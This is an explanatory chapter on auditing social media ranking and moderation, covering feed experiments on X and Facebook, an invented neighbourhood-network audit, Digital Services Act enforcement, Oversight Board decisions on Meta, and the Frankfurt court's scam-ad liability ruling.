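The Meta experiments took people off an algorithm that most had used for years. If the algorithm had already influenced their views or whom they followed, removing it for three months might not undo that. Gauthier and colleagues tested this on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the assignment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

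| Outcome, in standard deviations | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

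An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, combined attitudes should have moved by about −0.12, but they hardly moved. The effects of switching it on are small but not trivial. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed.

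Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes partly from whom people follow. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists. Their chronological feeds, which contain only posts from accounts they follow, then had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would therefore keep seeing much of what it had promoted. This would explain why the Meta experiments found so little, though nobody has tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for Facebook users.

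Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who kept the default in ways that made them react more strongly to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other known characteristics without changing the result, but they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and most participants' compliance was self-reported. The effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

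The experiment is good evidence that X's ranking changed some people's opinions. It doesn't show that the change was harmful, and a conservative may think these people became better informed. It also can't show that the ranking failed, because X had never published an intended outcome for its users' political opinions. People may or may not want an objective to take this effect into account.

The result of a test can depend on when it is run. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated how users would have behaved with a chronological feed in different months. Engagement fell on average, as in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, but it rose in about a third of the months. An auditor who tested in one of those months would have reached the opposite conclusion.

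### What short experiments on individuals can miss

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that experiments that randomise individuals tend to underestimate what social media does to a society. One reason is that people influence each other. They cite an experiment in which Facebook let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. This led directly to about 60,000 extra votes, but it led to another 280,000 through users' friends. In general,

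effect of changing everyone's feed = direct effect + effect through other people

A trial that compares individuals mostly measures the first term, which here accounted for 60,000 of 340,000 votes, or 18%. The second term can be negative, so a feed change that looks useful in a small trial may be less useful when everyone has it.

Sharing between friends also weakens the contrast between the two groups, because a person with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and passed on. One remedy is to randomise whole clusters of connected people, such as towns or online communities. Companies have used such designs for years to test their own products, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, but the Meta collaboration randomised individuals. Cluster trials may miss small effects, because a trial with 200 towns has only 200 independent units, however many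 people live in them.

A ranking's effect on the people who write posts is harder to test. If a new ranking applies to 1% of a politician's audience, the politician has almost no reason to write differently. If it applies to everyone, the politician may no longer benefit from angry posts. Publishers and political parties adapted their posts after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, and an experiment on a few thousand readers would not have revealed this. Stray and colleagues suspect that their six-month experiment was long enough for users to adjust fully to the new rankings, but it gave writers no reason to change their posts. Milli and colleagues compared the algorithm's timeline with a chronological one, but if people had already learned to write angrier tweets because the algorithm rewarded them, both timelines would contain those tweets and the audit would understate the algorithm's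 influence.

Short trials can also suggest the opposite of the long-term effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of smokers who quit for two weeks, become irritable and gain weight. Researchers who ended their study then would conclude that smoking is good for people.

These arguments are strong reasons not to treat a null result from a short trial as proof that a ranking is harmless, but they aren't evidence that it is harmful. The claim that feeds have polarised a country still needs evidence from cluster trials, long-term data or natural experiments, such as a feature that reached some places before others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend combining such methods because each depends on different assumptions, so a result that holds across several is less likely to be an artefact of one. They also accept that trials that randomise individuals suit some questions. For example,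 a trial in which people give up social media for a month is useful to someone considering the same, because their friends would stay online, as the participants' friends did.

### An audit procedure for contested harm

An outcome audit is harder when people disagree about the harm, because each side can reject the other's measure of success. The studies above suggest a procedure that at least makes clear what the two sides disagree about:

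1. *State the intended outcome before the test.* The statement should specify whose lives are supposed to improve, how the auditor will measure this and when. Milli and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, which is why readers can see that one of them failed.
2. *Measure the harm under each side's definition.* Each side should write its definition before anyone sees the results, or it could pick whichever measure turns out to suit it.
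3. *Compare the ranking with a realistic alternative.* This should be something the platform might really adopt, such as its present ranking or a milder demotion. A chronological feed is a convenient baseline, but on Facebook it showed people more untrustworthy content. The auditor also needs a record of every change to either ranking during the test.
4. *Report the results by group.* At a minimum, the groups should include the people the posts attack and the people who seek such posts out.
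5. *Fix in advance what result would change the objective.* The test must also be precise enough to detect that result.

In an invented example, a social network for neighbours wants to demote posts that its classifier flags as attacks on a religious minority, including posts that blame the minority for a flood. Two members of its advisory board disagree about what the harm is. Clara thinks the harm is that the posts drive members of the minority off the platform. David thinks the harm is that other residents come to believe the accusation and treat the minority worse.

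The network randomly assigns 200 towns to the present ranking or the demotion for six months. Most readers of a local post live in the same town, so the test includes some of the effects on friends and on the people who write posts. Clara and David agree beforehand that the demotion must lower each of their measures by at least two percentage points. Each estimated change has a margin of error of one percentage point.

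| | Present ranking | Demotion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective: views of flagged posts, per 10,000 views | 50 | 25 | Met |
| Clara: minority members who stopped posting | 18% | 13% | Pass |
| David: other residents who believe the accusation | 22% | 22% | Fail |

An enforcement audit would find that the demotion worked, since views of flagged posts halved. It also achieved its purpose by Clara's definition, but not by David's. The margin of error was small enough to rule out even the two-point fall he asked for. If the margin had been four points, the test would have been inconclusive by his definition.

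Breaking the views down by group suggests why:

| Group | Share of all views | Flagged posts per 10,000 views, present ranking | With demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the minority | 10% | 100 | 20 |
| Residents who follow the accusers | 10% | 160 | 150 |
| Other residents | 80% | 30 | 10 |

The demotion protected members of the minority from most of the posts, but people who followed the accusers still saw nearly as many as before. Most other residents saw fewer, but they may never have taken the accusation seriously. The network could check this by reporting beliefs separately for followers and other residents.

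Clara and David also have to agree beforehand on what to do if the results are split. They might decide to keep a demotion that passes only Clara's test, and then try adding a note about the real cause of the flood to posts that the accusers' followers see. David could instead insist on removing the accusation, which would need its own test and would restrict more speech. A third board member who worries mainly about restricting speech would want the audit to include another measure from the start, such as how many views harmless posts about the flood lost because of the demotion, and would want the network to withdraw the demotion if that number exceeded a set limit.

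## Legal audits, data access and outside review

Clara and David could agree on a test because they sat on the network's advisory board and the network was willing to run it. Most people who object to a platform's objective depend on others to get the data and force a change if the results are bad. The European Union's Digital Services Act divides that work among auditors, researchers and regulators. Courts can also order disclosure in individual cases, and Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions.

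### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Act places its strictest duties on services that reach about a tenth of the EU's population each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them. In August 2026, the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of these services (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Four articles of the Act matter most for moderation objectives.

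Article 34 requires a platform to assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year, including those from its ranking and moderation systems. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public health, children, elections and "civic discourse". Freedom of expression is one of the fundamental rights, so the platform must also assess the risk of removing too much.

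Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, such as changing the ranking or the moderation process. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but must provide all relevant data and answer the auditor's questions. If the result isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

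Article 40 lets researchers apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The regulator checks that they are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data, then sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. This procedure began in October 2025. The Commission's detailed rules mention test results for new features as data researchers might request. In principle, researchers could therefore ask for the kind of evidence about Facebook's ranking that the public got only through Frances Haugen's leak. A separate part of Article 40 covers access to public posts.

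| Reviewer | What it can see | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Any data relevant to the platform's duties | Nothing, but the platform must answer its recommendations |
| European Commission | Internal documents and data, and explanations of algorithms | Compliance with the Act, and fines |
| Approved researcher | Data that a regulator has approved for one project | Nothing |
| Court | Evidence in one case | Removal, damages and disclosure |
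| Oversight Board | Meta's answers to its questions, and public posts | Removal or restoration of the posts in its cases |

### Who decides what harms civic discourse

The Act doesn't define civic discourse. Suppose a platform demotes the civil rights group's angry post about closed polling stations. One person may think this protects civic discourse by keeping debate calm, while another may think it damages civic discourse by hiding a complaint about voting rights, and both could cite Article 34.

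The platform chooses what to measure when it writes its risk assessment. It might measure hostility between parties, the spread of false claims about elections or how many people take part in political discussion, and each measure could favour a different ranking. The auditor then decides whether the assessment was adequate, and the Commission can disagree with both the platform and the auditor. If the Commission imposes a fine, the platform can challenge it in the EU's courts.

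The term could reasonably be left open, because a fixed definition would soon miss new kinds of manipulation and would write one contested view of healthy debate into law. But the vagueness means a platform can't know in advance which ranking will satisfy the Commission, and a critic can't easily show that the platform chose the wrong measure.

### What the published audits tested

Platforms published the first round of audits in late 2024. Ernst & Young audited Facebook and Instagram, KPMG audited TikTok and FTI Consulting audited X. The auditors reached a conclusion on each duty in the Act, mainly by interviewing staff, inspecting documents and testing samples. They found that platforms met some duties and fell short on others.

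These audits mostly tested whether platforms followed procedure. An auditor can establish that a platform carried out a risk assessment, considered the right categories and switched on the measures it described. This check is useful because a platform could otherwise describe a safeguard it never built. But Clara and David couldn't have learned from such an audit whether fewer people left the network or believed the accusation about the flood.

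The word "effective" in Article 35 could support a stricter test. An auditor could ask for a randomised trial of each major measure, or at least for figures from before and after it was introduced. But the Act doesn't specify which outcome to measure or how large an improvement counts as effective, and an auditor hired by the platform has little reason to pick a demanding standard.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

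In December 2025 the Commission issued its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. It fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted to study public posts. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Researchers will have to test whether the plan gives them usable data.

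The Commission had also reached a preliminary view in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In the same announcement it criticised Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and contesting moderation decisions. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's promises to make its complaint systems easier to use.

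Regulators also targeted ranking design. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced that it had preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the Act. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) describes a complaint about the "For You" feed, the main feed that TikTok's algorithm selects. In a rabbit hole, a feed shows someone more and more of one kind of video. Each video may be lawful and fairly harmless, so a classifier that judges posts one at a time would not detect the problem. A ranking score that adds up predicted reactions to each video would also miss it unless engineers add a term for what the viewer has already seen.

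The most detailed finding concerns advertising. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) described millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram that people in the EU had seen billions of times. The Commission said Meta had given too little attention in its risk assessment to known tactics, such as fake videos in which public figures seem to recommend an investment. It also faulted the measures Meta took, saying, for example, that Meta had failed to detect accounts that scammers created to post large numbers of ads.

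According to the Commission, the risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. The Act required yearly audits during the same period, so yearly audits evidently don't ensure that a platform fixes a problem it has identified itself. Besides reviewing documents, the Commission counted how often people saw the ads. But its suggested remedies, such as verifying advertisers and training reviewers, are mostly procedures, and none specifies how far exposure or financial losses should fall.

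The TikTok and scam findings are preliminary. Both companies can respond before the Commission decides, and a final decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### The Oversight Board's review of Meta's new policy

The Oversight Board can examine lawful speech without a government's involvement, and its decisions on individual posts bind Meta. In April 2025 it published decisions on 11 posts, its first to address the changes Meta announced that January. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without publishing what, if anything, it had done to check their effect on human rights. The new policy didn't alter the outcome of any of the 11 cases.

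The Board's members disagreed about six of the posts. In four of these cases, the majority's reasoning depended on how closely it thought the post was linked to discrimination or violence. It let Meta keep two videos that objected to transgender people's access to women's toilets and sports, and ordered the removal of two anti-migrant posts from Poland and Germany. All the members agreed that three posts calling for violence during the 2024 riots in Britain should be removed.

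Two further posts showed South Africa's apartheid-era flag. The Board found that they broke one of Meta's rules, but a majority still wanted them to stay up because removal wasn't the least restrictive way to address the harm. Auditors checking enforcement against the written policy would have counted leaving them up as a mistake. The Board also considers whether the policy is justified, which those auditors take for granted.

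The Board's 17 recommendations included asking Meta to assess how the new hate speech policy affected LGBTQ people, immigrants and users in poorer parts of the world, and to report back every six months. The Board also asked Meta to keep comparing Community Notes with professional fact-checking, particularly where false claims could endanger the public. This work would be closer to an outcome audit than most of what the Digital Services Act's auditors have done. But Meta can decline these recommendations, unlike the Board's decisions on posts.

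### The training data behind two missed posts

In February 2026 the Oversight Board asked for an audit of a different part of the system. Its *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerns two posts that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. One was a Facebook video about Brazilian footballers, viewed more than 22,000 times. The other, which 62 people reported, was an Instagram comment under a video condemning a racist incident in Ireland.

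Meta's systems missed both posts several times:

1. Classifiers picked out both posts as possible violations. They then judged the Brazilian post to be allowed and took no action on the Irish comment because they couldn't confidently identify its language, which was English.
2. Users reported both posts, but the reports didn't get enough priority to reach a human reviewer.
3. Users appealed, and human reviewers left both posts up. A routing fault had sent the Brazilian post to someone without Portuguese for its initial assessment.
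4. Meta removed the posts only after the Board had selected the cases.

The Board recommended that Meta audit the training data for its hate speech systems and keep adding examples of emojis in all languages. It said it would consider the recommendation implemented once Meta gave it detailed results of the first audit and a list of improvements.

Meta replied on its page *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), which it updated in April 2026, and marked the recommendation "Implementing in Full". It wrote that its training data already includes emojis across languages, that it generally updates the data daily, and that it monitors the classifiers' precision. The Board had asked for detailed results, but Meta promised only to "consider how to share relevant insights" with the Board in a confidential update.

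The explanation also doesn't resolve the main problem. These two posts stayed up, so they would not have lowered the classifiers' precision. Daily updates may not help either, because Meta's classifiers learn from human decisions, and human reviewers got both posts wrong. An audit would have to search for hateful emojis that both the classifiers and the reviewers missed.

Meta also accepted a recommendation to monitor emojis around major sporting events. It declined to take new action on a third recommendation, to combine its measures against hateful campaigns, because it considered that work already done.

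The Board could not run this audit itself. It relied on Meta's account of what the classifiers had done. It also searched the Meta Content Library, a research tool for public posts, and examined the 150 posts with the monkey emoji that had the most engagement. Some were racist, some condemned racism and many just showed monkeys. This confirmed that the emoji's meaning depends on context, but a search of public posts can't show which examples a classifier was trained on. The Board also can't order Meta to retrain a classifier, change a threshold or alter the weights in its feed.

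### The German ruling on ranked advertisements

Courts can go further in a single case. Scammers used the logo of Finanzfluss, a German financial education company, and the face of its co-founder, Thomas Kehl, in fake profiles and ads that led people to WhatsApp groups promoting fraudulent investments. Finanzfluss reported nearly 260 violations to Meta in August 2024 alone, and Meta took up to 62 days to remove some of them, according to The Express Tribune's *German court rules Meta liable for fake ads on Instagram, Facebook* (2026). New fakes appeared almost daily, and Finanzfluss had to assign a full-time employee to find and report them.

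Finanzfluss and Kehl sued Meta. Meta relied on Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, which exempts a host from liability for users' illegal content if it doesn't know about the content or removes it quickly after finding out. On 16 September 2026 the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected this defence and ordered Meta to remove the content, pay damages, and disclose details of the fake ads and the revenue they brought in.

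The decision builds on a June ruling about a driving app and pornographic websites. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Information society services* (2026), a company controls users' information if its algorithm determines how, under what conditions and in what order that information spreads. A company with such control can't claim the exemption, even if the process is automatic and nobody there has seen the content.

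Albrecht (2026), in *LG Frankfurt a.M.: Betreiber eines sozialen Netzwerkes haftet für sog. Scam-Ads*, quotes the Frankfurt court's application of this test. Advertisers choose an audience and make a bid, but Meta runs the auction by its own rules and decides who finally sees the ad. The auction includes a quality score that penalises features such as sensational language. Meta argued that this was a purely formal check, but the court held that running the auction was enough to give Meta control. The court reasoned the same way about ordinary posts, because Meta's ranking determines whose feeds they appear in and when.

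Supporters of liability can point to Meta's incentives. *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) cites internal documents, obtained by Reuters, in which Meta projected that about 10% of its annual revenue would come from ads for scams and illegal goods. The paper also says that Meta took down a suspected scam ad only if its systems put the chance of fraud at 95% or higher. If those scores are calibrated, this rule implies that Meta treated removing an honest ad as 19 times as bad as leaving up a scam. Victims bear most of the losses from scam ads that stay up, so damages make Meta take some of those losses into account.

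In *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, Johnson (2026) argues that ranking a post automatically is different from knowing what it contains, and that no platform could know about every illegal post. She adds that liability punishes platforms instead of fraudsters, and that using algorithms less would make ads less relevant and raise costs for small businesses. Her first point doesn't rebut the court's reasoning, because the court treats control as a separate ground from knowledge. Still, a platform without the exemption may have to pay for posts it had no realistic chance of finding.

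Lawyers disagree about how far the June ruling goes. FitzGerald, in *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg* (2026), thinks that on its face the ruling destroys the EU's equivalent of Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. The law firm De Bandt doesn't think that every platform with a ranking algorithm loses its exemption from liability. A platform that does lose it isn't automatically liable, because the person suing still needs a valid claim under some other law (Dreyfus, *Online platform liability and algorithms*, 2026).

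The ruling also gives platforms an incentive to show the newest posts first, because the court contrasted Meta's ranking with purely chronological feeds and a platform might regain the exemption by switching to one. Yet the chronological feed in the 2020 Facebook experiment showed people more content from untrustworthy sources. Article 35 also calls for large platforms to adjust their ranking to reduce harm, which involves the kind of control that could make them lose the exemption. Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca (2026), in *When Hosting Becomes Doing*, note this tension with the duties of large platforms. Under the Act, steps taken in good faith to comply with EU law don't by themselves remove the exemption. This may protect a demotion but probably not the rest of the ranking.

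Meta disagrees with the judgment, which was not final when the court announced it. The case for liability is stronger for paid ads than for ordinary posts, since Meta takes money for each ad and can check who is paying. The court gave that difference little weight in its reasoning.

### Whether mandatory audits suppress lawful speech

Hardly anyone defends investment fraud, so a law that makes platforms remove more of it restricts little speech that people value. Penalties have a different effect when people dispute the harm. Ben thinks a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a missed violation, so he removes posts only above a probability of 0.9. Suppose a regulator now adds an expected penalty to each kind of mistake, in the same units as Ben's costs of 9 and 1:

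threshold = (9 + penalty for a wrongful removal) / (10 + both penalties)

| Penalty for a miss | Penalty for a wrongful removal | Ben's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 72 | 0.90 |

If the regulator punishes only misses, Ben has to act as though he shared Ana's values. Equal penalties for misses and wrongful removals would still push him to remove more. His threshold would stay the same only if the regulator punished wrongful removals nine times as heavily as misses, which would mean adopting his view of the two mistakes.

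Critics think state-mandated audits push platforms to remove lawful posts even when no one orders them to. A platform audited for its effect on civic discourse can easily show how many posts it removed or demoted, but it has more trouble counting the legitimate arguments that people never saw. In July 2025 the Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee argued that the Act also threatens American speech, because platforms often apply the same rules worldwide. Free-speech advocates who usually have little in common with those Republicans worry about liability as well. Schmon (2026) raised this concern for EFF in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*, and Conventus Law's *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* predicts that platforms without the exemption will have to choose between aggressive automated moderation and serious legal risk.

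The Act contains some protection against this. Platforms must assess risks to free expression, apply their own rules with regard for users' rights, give reasons for removals and let users appeal. Meta's new commitments on complaints could help people whose posts it wrongly removed. But in its recent findings on TikTok's feed and Meta's scam ads, the Commission faulted both platforms for doing too little. If enforcement continues mainly in that direction, platforms will have a stronger reason to avoid missing harmful content than to avoid wrongful removals.

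Supporters of audits may reply that an auditor can test a platform against its own stated aims without deciding which lawful speech is harmful. Meta said in January 2025 that it would remove fewer posts by mistake and accept catching less harmful content. An auditor with access to American data could label samples of removed and remaining posts under both the old and new policies to measure both changes. A conservative who wants proof that wrongful removals fell and a gay user who wants to know how many more insults people now see could use the same report, without the state deciding whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

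This reply works best if the platform has stated its aim precisely enough for an audit to show whether it missed it. X, for example, has stated no aim for its users' political opinions, so an auditor would have nothing to test. A platform that expects an audit might also choose aims it can't miss. A law could require each platform to publish the intended outcome of its main ranking and removal systems, how it will measure that outcome, and what result would count as failure. It could then fine platforms that hide or misreport the results. Such a law would put much less pressure on lawful speech than a penalty for harming civic discourse. But it would do nothing about a platform that openly states an aim its critics reject and then achieves it.
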